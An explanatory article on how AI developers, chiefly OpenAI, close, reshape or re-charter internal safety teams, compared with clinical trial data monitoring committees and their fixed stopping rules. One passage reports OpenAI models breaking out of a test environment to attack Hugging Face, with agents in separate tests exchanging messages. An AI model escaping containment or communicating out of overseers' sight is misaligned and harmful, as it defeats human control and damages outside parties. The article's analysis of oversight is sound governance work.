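# Disbandment, reconstitution and charter changes of AI developers' internal safety bodies

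## AI companies' safety bodies and clinical trial monitoring committees

An internal safety body is a team, advisory group or board committee inside an AI developer that studies, assesses or decides on the risks of the company's models. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and describe what they will do if a model has them. Since 2023, developers have closed some safety bodies, changed the members or powers of others, and rewritten the frameworks those bodies apply. They could make most of these changes at will because the company that builds a model also sets up the body that assesses its risks.

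Drug companies also test their own products, and medicine has an older arrangement for overseeing this. In many clinical trials, a data monitoring committee independent of the company reviews the results as they come in and recommends whether the trial should continue. The committee's charter sets its membership, powers, procedures and decision rules. It is in place before anyone can see results and is hard to change midway. The comparison with AI is useful, but several bodies called "safety teams" do a different job from a trial committee, so closing one does not mean the same thing as closing a trial committee.

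### What a data monitoring committee does

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 2,000 patients, half to a new heart drug and half to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. After a year, 62 patients have died. The sponsor, meaning the company or institution that runs and usually pays for the trial, knows the total but not how many deaths were in each group. An even split would be no cause for alarm, but if 45 of the dead were taking the drug, somebody ought to stop the trial. Yet if the sponsor's staff looked at the split every few months, they might start to run the trial differently, perhaps by recruiting healthier patients or losing interest in an outcome they had planned to measure, and that would make the final result hard to trust.

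The sponsor of a clinical trial convenes a committee of outsiders to review the trial's interim results, so that the sponsor does not have to. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), a law firm's summary of advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the committee's main responsibility as recommending to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells add that the committee is often the only group with access to "unblinded" safety and efficacy data, meaning results by treatment group, while the trial is running. In the example, the committee would see the 45 and the 17, and the sponsor would hear only the committee's recommendation.

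The sponsor then decides whether to follow the committee's advice. Only the committee sees the evidence, but it has no veto. If the sponsor declines the advice, it does so on the record. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA advises committees to state their recommendations clearly and keep separate minutes for open and closed sessions, and notes its right to request those records once the trial is complete. The sponsor should also examine why the committee recommended a change, because the reason may be something it must report by law, such as a raised rate of serious and unexpected side effects among patients on the drug.

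Many clinical trials run without a data monitoring committee. Al-Faruque (2024), in *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*, reported that in the past committees were typical of trials in serious diseases with "significant morbidity or mortality", although the FDA thinks this has changed in recent years. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is labelled "not for implementation" and "non-binding", and was still a draft in July 2026. Once finalised, it will replace guidance from March 2006 (National Law Review, *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring*, 2024). Even final FDA guidance is advice, so much of a committee's standing comes from what regulators and other researchers expect of a credible trial.

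### Four kinds of safety body

AI developers' safety bodies fall into four kinds: research teams, teams that assess models, internal advisory groups that review those assessments, and board committees. OpenAI has had at least one of each.

Research teams, such as OpenAI's alignment team, look for ways to make models safe. The reporters Lopatto and Field write that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the team helps train models in ways that "align with human values". They put the number of people working on safety at OpenAI at about 200. Such a team produces training methods and findings that may apply to every model the company makes, but it does not decide whether a given model should be released.

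Assessment teams test particular models. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team has done this work, although press reports and the company disagree about whether the team still exists as a unit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, sets the rules for the tests. Each model it covers goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would be cause for concern. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. If automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can follow them with "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or laboratory studies by outside firms. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which is meant to help determine whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires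 stronger safeguards.

The report goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from different departments. They judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, whether the planned safeguards are good enough. They can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose conditions. Under the framework, they should try to keep their proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. Review by the group may since have become less strictly required. The 2025 framework has the group review every Capabilities Report, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

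OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, sits above management as a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with the authority to halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. The dates of these delays and the reasons for them are not public.

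| Kind of body | Example at OpenAI | What it produces | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Alignment team | Training methods, findings | No formal power |
| Assessment team | Preparedness team (status in dispute) | Test results on particular models | Only by persuading others |
| Internal advisory group | Safety Advisory Group | Findings on thresholds and safeguards; recommendations | It can recommend a delay; leadership decides |
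| Board committee | Safety and Security Committee | Oversight, requests for information, orders to wait | Yes |

The last column covers formal powers, which do not explain every delay. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A manager close to the tests may have considerable influence that no charter mentions, but it depends on the person, and a successor may not inherit it.

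### Which bodies resemble a trial committee

Only the advisory group and the board committee resemble clinical trial monitoring committees, and each does so only partly. Both receive evidence about a particular product and give a view on whether it should go ahead.

Much like a clinical trial monitoring committee, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leaves the decision to others. But its members help run the company whose model they are judging. A trial monitoring committee made up of the drug sponsor's own executives could not be called independent.

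The Safety and Security Committee is further removed from management and, unlike trial committees, can stop a release outright. But it is less independent than this suggests. When Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, the committee's members were part-time, and the group could find no public evidence that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the company.

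A larger difference is who sees the evidence. In a clinical trial, the monitoring committee sees the interim results and the sponsor does not. At OpenAI, the company sees everything first. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its leadership briefs its safety committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. This weakens the committee's veto, because the committee depends on management to tell it about problems that might warrant one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Staff had noticed as early as May that AI agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain points out that it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier containment failures.

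The best-known safety team to be closed, OpenAI's Superalignment, was a research team. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 and folded its remaining members into broader research efforts, Fortune (2024) reported. When OpenAI divided up its safety work in 2023, it gave Superalignment the problem of aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence and gave safety assessments to Preparedness, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Nothing in that division gave Superalignment a say over releases, so closing it was not equivalent to dissolving a monitoring committee. It was more like a drug company shutting the laboratory where it looks for safer compounds while its trials, and the committees monitoring them, continue. That may be a serious loss, and perhaps a worse one over ten years than losing a committee, but it removes no check on the product now being tested.

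*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a reason not to draw the line so sharply. The three safety researchers, whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed it to the advisory group and the board committee as the holders of oversight responsibility. They claimed that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else does, and that their own dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The writers have an obvious interest in the matter, but two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the kind of work an overseer relies on. If they are right, a company can weaken its committees by frightening or scattering the researchers below them, without changing any charter.

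### One document where a trial has several

A clinical trial's rules come in separate parts. The charter governs the monitoring committee, and the study protocol sets out whom the trial will enrol, what it will measure and when. Stopping rules specify how large a difference between the groups, at each review of the data, should lead the committee to recommend ending the trial. The stopping rules are often in a statistical plan or an annex to the charter, but wherever they are, a statistician can find them and check them separately from the other rules.

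A safety framework combines the functions of a trial's charter, protocol and stopping rules. The charter-like part of OpenAI's framework defines the Safety Advisory Group's role, leaves the final decision to leadership and has the board committee oversee both. The part that corresponds to a protocol covers which models need testing and how. For instance, testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that the score approximates what a determined attacker could get out of it. Under the stopping rules, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, meaning it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

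Other developers' frameworks have much the same elements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of several frameworks by the evaluation organisation METR, includes conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations, accountability arrangements and procedures for updating the policy itself. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the core of the idea as risk thresholds that a company sets in advance. The company commits to particular precautions at each threshold and is prepared to pause if they are not in place.

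Because one document sets out who judges a model, how it is tested and what counts as passing, a single revision can change all three, and an outsider has to compare the two versions line by line to find out what changed. The people who apply the rules also help revise them, since the Safety Advisory Group considers whether new research justifies an update to the framework. The stopping rules are also looser than a trial's. OpenAI fixes its warning scores in advance, but whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Trial committees also use judgement, but they do so against a written number, which makes any departure from it easy to see.

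A clinical trial protocol covers one trial and then lapses, whereas an AI developer's safety framework has to cover every model the company will build. Tests that were difficult for the models of 2023 would reveal little about those of 2026, so developers have to revise their frameworks, and a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its older framework. The company says the two together describe its practices. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI wrote the newer one to comply with Californian and European rules, and objects that it omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If that is correct, the advisory group's powers depend on the older framework, which OpenAI is freer to change.

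### Names for the changes

Disbandment is the end of a safety body as a unit with its own head, staff and remit. Absorption is disbandment in which the work passes to people in other teams. One example is OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its head had become the company's "chief futurist". Staff who move may be given different work, so a report of transfers is only weak evidence that anyone has taken over the team's work.

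Reconstitution means replacing a body's members, leader or powers while its function continues. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 by making recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, it had a new chair, Altman was no longer a member, and it shared the authority to delay releases.

A charter change is a revision of the rules a safety body applies or works under, including the safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after the Hugging Face attack and after finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. A change is mid-course if the company makes it after learning the relevant results but before making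 the decision that depends on them. In a clinical trial, the equivalent would be changing the stopping rule after seeing how many patients had died in each arm.

These categories can overlap. When a board gives a committee new members and new powers on the same day, it has both reconstituted it and changed its charter.

### Four questions for every case

Companies choose their own words for such events, and "streamlining" or "strengthening" may describe almost any of them. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written as he took a seat on the Safety and Security Committee, asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Four questions help to do that:

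1. Who does the work now?
2. Who can object?
3. Who must listen?
4. What had the company promised?

A clinical trial monitoring committee reviews the trial's results and can object by recommending that the sponsor change or stop the trial. The charter requires the sponsor to consider the recommendation, and the sponsor knows that the FDA may later read the committee's minutes.

The questions are also useful in the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, where the answers are harder to get. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and split its work across existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), since updated, reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team's leads now report to Jain. In both accounts, OpenAI employees still do the assessments. The accounts differ on whether those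 employees still form a unit with its own head and remit. Under either account, the Safety Advisory Group keeps its right to object and OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was "standing up a dedicated team (Preparedness)" to drive its work on catastrophic risk. By April 2025, the main text of its framework made only "our team" responsible for developing evaluations. If the Financial Times was right that the team was disbanded, OpenAI broke with its summit statement but complied with the wording of the newer framework.

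## How a trial committee's charter is fixed, and how it can be changed

A drug company that wants to change its monitoring committee or the committee's rules halfway through a trial faces more obstacles than an AI developer reorganising a safety team, but few of those obstacles are legal. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. Sponsors of other trials have only guidance, currently the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), though a 2024 draft goes further in places. Sponsors keep to a charter mainly because they need a result that regulators will believe, and changing it at the wrong moment can destroy the result's credibility.

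### What a charter contains

In its draft, the FDA recommends that every committee work under a written charter stating its purpose, the questions it should answer and the recommendations it may make. Much of the rest is procedure that becomes important when people disagree. The charter covers how the sponsor selects members and checks them for conflicts of interest, who can vote, how many members make a quorum, how often they meet and when they can call an extra meeting. It also sets the schedule of interim analyses and names the people who will prepare the results by treatment group and anyone outside the committee who may see them.

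The charter sets out the criteria for ending a trial early. The FDA advises putting them in the trial's statistical analysis plan too, so anyone who wanted to change them quietly would have to change both documents. The charter should also make clear that the committee must not redesign the trial once it has seen results by group.

Sponsors can start from a model charter written by DAMOCLES, a British research project on monitoring committees. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005) describes how the group reviewed published work, interviewed experienced members and studied four committees that had faced difficult decisions. The group found that practice varied widely, and wrote the charter to make it more consistent. Researchers have continued to use the model, for instance in Queen Mary University of London's *DAMOCLES Charter DMC*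 (2022).

Under the model charter's sample wording, the committee's main duty is to alert the people running the trial if the results are likely to convince "a broad range of clinicians" that one treatment is clearly right or wrong for patients, or if it becomes evident that the trial will give no clear answer. The wording contains no numbers; these come from the statistical guidelines, which the charter should set out or refer to. If members disregard a guideline, they should record why.

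### From the first draft to the first review

Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter, but the other has to agree to it.

A trial committee's charter would ideally be settled before the first patient enrols, and the FDA sees many advantages in holding the committee's first meeting by then. Members can review the protocol, suggest changes and discuss how they would respond to hypothetical results. Nobody can suspect them of shaping the trial to suit its results, because there are none yet. A prospective member with serious doubts about the trial can still decline to join.

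The sponsor usually proposes the statistical method for deciding whether to stop a trial early. The committee should review the method before it is final, so that members accept it as their guide before they know what decision it will lead to. The FDA typically asks for the finished stopping plan before interim monitoring begins. It may also ask for the charter, which it reads alongside the protocol.

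The trial then enrols patients and collects results. At a point set in the protocol, perhaps after a certain number of deaths, a statistician divides the results by treatment group and presents them to the committee in a closed session.

That first comparison of the groups is the real deadline for the charter. In its draft, the FDA wants every member's agreement documented before any interim analysis, and ideally by the start of the trial. A charter that the two sides sign after 500 patients have enrolled is late, but if nobody has compared the groups, nobody can have fitted the rules to the results. Hiding the names of the treatments does not help much. The FDA counts results labelled "A" and "B" as unblinded, because a large gap between them is informative even to someone who does not know which is the drug.

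People who know a trial's interim results can influence the trial without meaning to. The FDA warns in its 2006 guidance that an employee who knows the results may give them away by a facial expression. If a statistician who knows them attends a planning meeting, they will affect any opinion the statistician offers about the trial's size or the outcomes it measures. The agency therefore sees an advantage in keeping the committee's statistician out of the running of the trial.

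### Why the limits come before the results

Each time a committee reviews a trial's results, a useless drug may appear to work by chance. A trial might give a heart drug to half its patients and a placebo to the other half, and end after 200 deaths. If the drug does nothing, each death is about as likely to be in one group as in the other. Statisticians express the gap between the groups as a number called z, which here is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of all deaths so far. With a useless drug, z is above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally accept that 5% risk of a false positive, which is a finding that the groups differ when the drug has had no effect.

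If the committee tests the results once, after all 200 deaths, the false-positive rate is 5%. If it also tests them after 100 deaths and uses a cutoff of 1.96 both times, the rate rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced reviews, it is about 14%. This is less than five times 5% because each review includes the deaths from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

The usual remedy is to set a limit for each review that keeps the overall rate at 5%. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised a plan in which the early limits are very strict and the last is close to the ordinary one. For reviews after 100 and 200 deaths, the limits are 2.80 and 1.98. Both correspond to a gap of about 28 deaths, which is much more striking among 100 deaths (36 against 64) than among 200 (86 against 114).

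Suppose that the first review finds 39 deaths on the drug and 61 on the placebo. The gap is 22 and z is 2.20, so under the plan the trial should continue. The sponsor learns the figures and persuades the committee to lower the first limit to 2.18. A trial that uses 2.18 at both reviews has an overall false-positive rate of 5%, but this sponsor has kept 1.98 for the final review. Using the lower limit from each plan raises the rate above 5%. The trial stops, and the company announces that its drug works.

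Lowering the limit produces more false positives over many trials. In 10,000 trials of useless drugs, the original limits would produce about 500 false positives. In about 240 trials, z at the first review would fall between 2.18 and 2.80. About 85 of those would have crossed the final limit if they had continued, and the other 155 or so would have correctly ended without a finding. If the sponsor lowers the limit every time, those 155 also become false positives, and the overall rate rises to about 6.6%.

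Even that figure assumes the sponsor would not set the first limit below 2.18. A sponsor willing to set it just below any observed z above 1.96 would have a false-positive rate of about 8.2%. The two sponsors could publish identical trials. A regulator could tell them apart only by knowing what each would have done if the results had been different, and no document records that. The FDA makes the same point about a sponsor who changes a protocol after seeing interim results, warning of biases that "can be neither quantified nor corrected".

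Other changes can do far more damage than an increase from 5% to 6.6%. If a trial records ten unrelated outcomes and the sponsor can choose the main one after seeing all ten, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of appearing to affect at least one. Both FDA documents list changes to outcomes, and to the subgroups that researchers plan to analyse, as examples of what can undermine a trial if anyone makes them knowing the results.

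A committee does not have to obey the limits fixed in advance. If the drug's benefit crosses a limit but a safety problem is emerging, members may want the trial to continue, and the FDA expects the sponsor to direct them to use their own judgement. Continuing does not increase the risk of a false positive, but stopping to declare a benefit before the results have reached the limit destroys control of the error rate.

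The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before ending a trial. In the example trial, a gap of 22 deaths between the two groups after 100 deaths would be too small to justify stopping if patients on the drug were doing better, but might well be enough if they were doing worse. False positives matter little when a committee stops a trial because the drug seems unlikely to show a benefit, since nobody will then claim that it works.

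### Moving the date of a review

A committee that planned to meet after 100 deaths may find that there have been 120 by the time it has the data, and limits calculated for evenly spaced reviews no longer quite fit. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed fixing a formula in advance and then calculating the limits from it.

Their method is called alpha spending, alpha being the statistician's name for the accepted false-positive rate. It treats the 5% as a budget. Before anyone sees results, the sponsor and the committee agree on how much of the budget the trial may have used by each stage. One formula, which gives limits close to O'Brien and Fleming's, is:

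α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 / √t)]

t is the fraction of the planned information that the trial has collected, in this case the deaths so far divided by 200. Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x. The formula approaches 0 as t approaches 0, and gives the full 5% when t is 1. At each review, the statistician works out how much of the budget has become available since the last one, then sets the limit so that a useless drug would have exactly that chance of crossing it for the first time at that review.

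| Deaths at first review | t | Budget used at first review | Limit at first review | Limit after 200 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.19% | 3.10 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.56% | 2.77 | 1.98 |
| 120 | 0.6 | 1.14% | 2.53 | 2.00 |

The overall false-positive rate is 5% in every row. A committee that meets late gets an easier first limit but a slightly harder final one. But lowering the first limit to 2.18 after 100 deaths would use up 2.9% of false-positive risk when the formula allows 0.56%, and anyone with the formula and the date of the meeting could detect it.

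Alpha spending's guarantee depends on the committee choosing its review dates for reasons unconnected with the gap between the groups. If members bring a review forward because they have seen the gap widening, the calculation no longer strictly holds, although with the usual formulas the error tends to be small.

### Permitted changes

Trials change for many reasons while they are running, and whether a change is acceptable depends largely on what the people proposing it know.

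Some changes to a trial are planned from the beginning. In an adaptive design, the protocol may provide for dropping one of several doses, or enrolling more patients, if the interim results meet certain conditions. The monitoring committee, or a separate committee set up for the purpose, then applies rules that others set before there were any results. The FDA advises such a committee not to look for new features of the trial to change after comparing the groups.

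Other changes rely only on totals. If fewer patients die than the sponsor expected, the trial may be too small to give a clear answer, and the sponsor can enlarge it. This is safe as long as whoever decides has seen only the total number of deaths across all treatment groups.

News from outside the trial is harder to deal with. If another company's trial of a similar drug reports an unexpected side effect, the monitoring committee is best placed to decide whether to continue, since it can check whether the same side effect is appearing in its own trial. But if the news suggests a different main outcome, the committee should not be the one to propose it, because it knows which outcomes are going well. The FDA recommends that such proposals come from the sponsor or from the steering committee, which helps run the trial and should not know each treatment group's results. A sponsor therefore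 benefits from not seeing the comparison between groups, because it can then change the trial without being suspected of chasing a favourable result.

Safety concerns override most of this. A committee that finds a serious problem can recommend lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, or warning everyone already in the trial. Before making an unplanned change based on interim results, a sponsor should ordinarily discuss it with the FDA, but if patients are in imminent danger, the sponsor should act as quickly as possible.

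The FDA usually prefers not to see a trial's interim comparisons, so that they cannot affect its view of proposed changes. But in its 2006 guidance, the agency said that a sponsor that has seen interim results and wants to change the protocol because of them can expect a request for those results. The research ethics boards at participating hospitals may also have to approve the change.

Records make it possible to reconstruct all this later. The committee should keep minutes and give the sponsor a written report after every meeting. If the committee wants no changes, the report can be a single sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed. If it wants a change, it should explain why without revealing more of the results than the sponsor needs. The sponsor should archive the data behind each interim analysis, because the FDA may ask for it after the trial.

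Neither FDA document contains a general procedure for amending the charter itself. Because both sides had to agree to the original, presumably neither can revise it alone, but a committee that wants to be sure of this should have it written into the charter.

### Removing members or closing the committee

The sponsor usually appoints the members, either alone or with the steering committee. It also pays them and defines their job. The FDA acknowledged in 2006 that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", and described independence as a matter of degree. It recommends that members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor beyond their fee, and no other role in the trial.

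The 2006 guidance does not cover how a sponsor may dismiss members or close a committee. Under the FDA's draft, a charter should contain procedures for adding or removing members and for disbanding the committee, and these should include informing the FDA and giving it the reasons. A sponsor could still disband its committee without permission, but it would be hard to do so without leaving an explanation on file with the agency that will later judge the trial.

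The DAMOCLES model charter includes a procedure for removing members who miss meetings. A member who misses one meeting should make sure to attend the next. One who misses two should be asked whether they wish to stay, and after a third absence the sponsor replaces them. The merit of this rule is that a member's opinion of the drug has no bearing on their removal. A charter that let the sponsor remove members whenever it thought this "appropriate" would also count as having a procedure, but it would give much less protection.

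Disagreement is more likely to cause trouble than absence, since the sponsor makes the final decision. The DAMOCLES group suggested that if the committee has serious concerns about a decision to override its advice, the two sides should meet, chaired by a senior member of the trial office or an outside expert. To argue its case, the committee will often have to reveal confidential results to the people running the trial, who can no longer safely make other changes once they know those results.

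A sponsor can override a committee without being less cautious than the committee. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone therapy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was both sponsor and funder. The study's monitoring plan included checks for breast cancer, which the FDA's draft gives as an example of a risk identified in advance. In the part of the study that tested oestrogen alone, however, strokes increased. The monitoring committee could not agree on whether to stop, and in February 2004 the NIH decided to end the treatment early.

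### What a sponsor stands to lose

The FDA seldom intervenes while a trial is running. In 2006 it wrote that it would "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make about stopping. Its leverage comes later, when the sponsor applies for approval and the agency decides how much the trial proves. For example, changing the main outcome could have what the FDA calls a "substantial impact" on a trial's ability to support approval if interim results could have prompted the change, whether or not the FDA can prove that they did. By then the sponsor may have spent years on the trial and may have no other trial to support its application.

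The American drug company Orexigen ran into this problem with LIGHT, a trial of about 8,900 patients meant to establish whether its weight-loss drug, Contrave, increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. When a quarter of the planned number of these events had occurred, patients on the drug had suffered about 41% fewer than patients on the placebo. These figures should have stayed confidential while the trial continued, but Orexigen made them public in March 2015 in connection with a patent. By the time half the planned number of events had occurred, the apparent advantage had shrunk to about 12%, which could easily have been chance. The trial ended early, and the FDA required a new one to answer the question.

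Orexigen spoiled the LIGHT trial by releasing numbers that its committee existed to keep private, even though it left the committee's membership and stopping rules unchanged. Neither LIGHT nor the Women's Health Initiative involved a sponsor dissolving its committee, so neither shows how the FDA would treat such a trial.

The deterrent also has gaps. It is strongest for a company that expects its drug to succeed and needs this trial to prove it. A sponsor that already expects to fail has less to lose by tampering, and one that is not seeking approval has little reason to fear what the FDA thinks of its evidence. Such a sponsor may still care what medical journal editors and other researchers think, but those people cannot demand the committee's minutes.

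## How safety teams are disbanded or absorbed

An AI developer that closes a safety team seldom has to explain why to anyone. By contrast, under the FDA's draft guidance, a drug company that disbands a trial's monitoring committee should tell the agency why. The public also tends to learn of a safety team's closure from someone other than the developer. Between May 2024 and August 2026, journalists or departing employees were the first to report the closure of four OpenAI teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI denies having closed Preparedness.

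### Superalignment

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had run the company's existing alignment team. Most of that team joined Superalignment with Leike, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

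OpenAI trained its models partly on people's judgements of their answers, but expected this method to fail once the models' work became too difficult for people to check. It therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then run it on a vast scale. To build this system, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside models. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests detected the misalignment.

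Such a plan needs a lot of compute (processing power on specialised chips). OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the Superalignment team never received anything close to that share. His half-dozen anonymous sources said that the team drew on a company-wide compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

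One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, and they differ enormously. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by the summer of 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the pledge | Each year | Over four years | Due in the team's first ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 80 units | about 17 units |
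| 5% every year | 5 units | 20 units | about 4 units |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 unit, then 17 | 20 units | about 1 unit |

On the first reading of the pledge, Kahn's sources describe a clear breach. On the third, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still been on schedule. The pledge set a total but didn't say how much was due at each stage, so nobody outside OpenAI could show that it had fallen behind.

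It was also unclear who was entitled to the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to aligning superhuman AI and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but said it expected many other teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20%. In the summer of 2024, when the team no longer existed, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This much broader category could include safety work on products already on sale.

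The team was losing influence well before it closed. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team after that. They described him as the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the team's compute shortage grew worse from then on, while another said it had existed from the start.

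Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation a few days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Superalignment had lasted ten months of its planned four years. It had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

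Leike explained himself in a series of posts on X. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. He also criticized OpenAI more broadly, saying its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI said it would continue the team's work by integrating it more deeply with its other research, and that it had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI started moving the work while Leike was still in charge, and the resignations did not cause the closure, though they may have hastened it. Altman conceded Leike's point that there was "a lot more to do". In a longer reply, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put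 much more effort into testing the models it was then developing than into theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe, which would change the work as well as move it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI's governance staff in April 2024, said in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some former members of the Superalignment team had joined teams where they could continue similar projects. But he also estimated that of about 30 people at OpenAI working on the safety of future, more general AI, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought people had been "individually giving up". Kokotajlo left before the team closed, so he must have relied partly on friends inside the company for these figures, and they cover more people than Superalignment employed. Still, they suggest that any promise to absorb a safety team has a weakness, because the company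 cannot make the reassigned researchers stay.

At the time, OpenAI also made departing employees sign an agreement that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was having the paperwork changed. Leike spoke out anyway. While he ran the team, he could take complaints to management, but management did not have to act on them. The researchers who stayed had no stronger right to be heard in their new teams.

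Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, drew the harshest conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. OpenAI had itself described its technology as a possible threat to humanity, and he argued that nothing it could have learned in ten months would justify closing the team it had set up to deal with that threat. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders were defending their jobs, but thought this implausible because both men could easily have found equally prestigious work making AI more capable. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think such fears are overblown and would see less harm in the closure. Salib's argument rests on what OpenAI said it believed, so it does not depend on whether these researchers are right.

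Salib's case is weak because he treats the end of the team as the end of the work. He wrote within days of the closure and did not discuss the company's claim that other researchers were taking the work over. Two years later OpenAI again had a unit called the Alignment team, and in June 2026 it was advertising for researchers to run alignment experiments there, so the company did not abandon the subject. It is much harder to establish how much of Superalignment's particular programme continued, and with how much compute, because there is no longer a single team whose share could be measured.

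### AGI Readiness

In October 2024, Miles Brundage, the head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced in an online post that he was leaving the company and that the team was disbanding. According to Quartz, the team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly what people can. Brundage thought the world was not ready, and neither were OpenAI and its rivals.

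It is not clear when the team began. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported that Brundage had been head of policy research and had only recently become senior adviser for AGI readiness. OpenAI seems to have made no public promise about the team's budget, size or lifetime, so closing it did not break a pledge like the one OpenAI had made to Superalignment.

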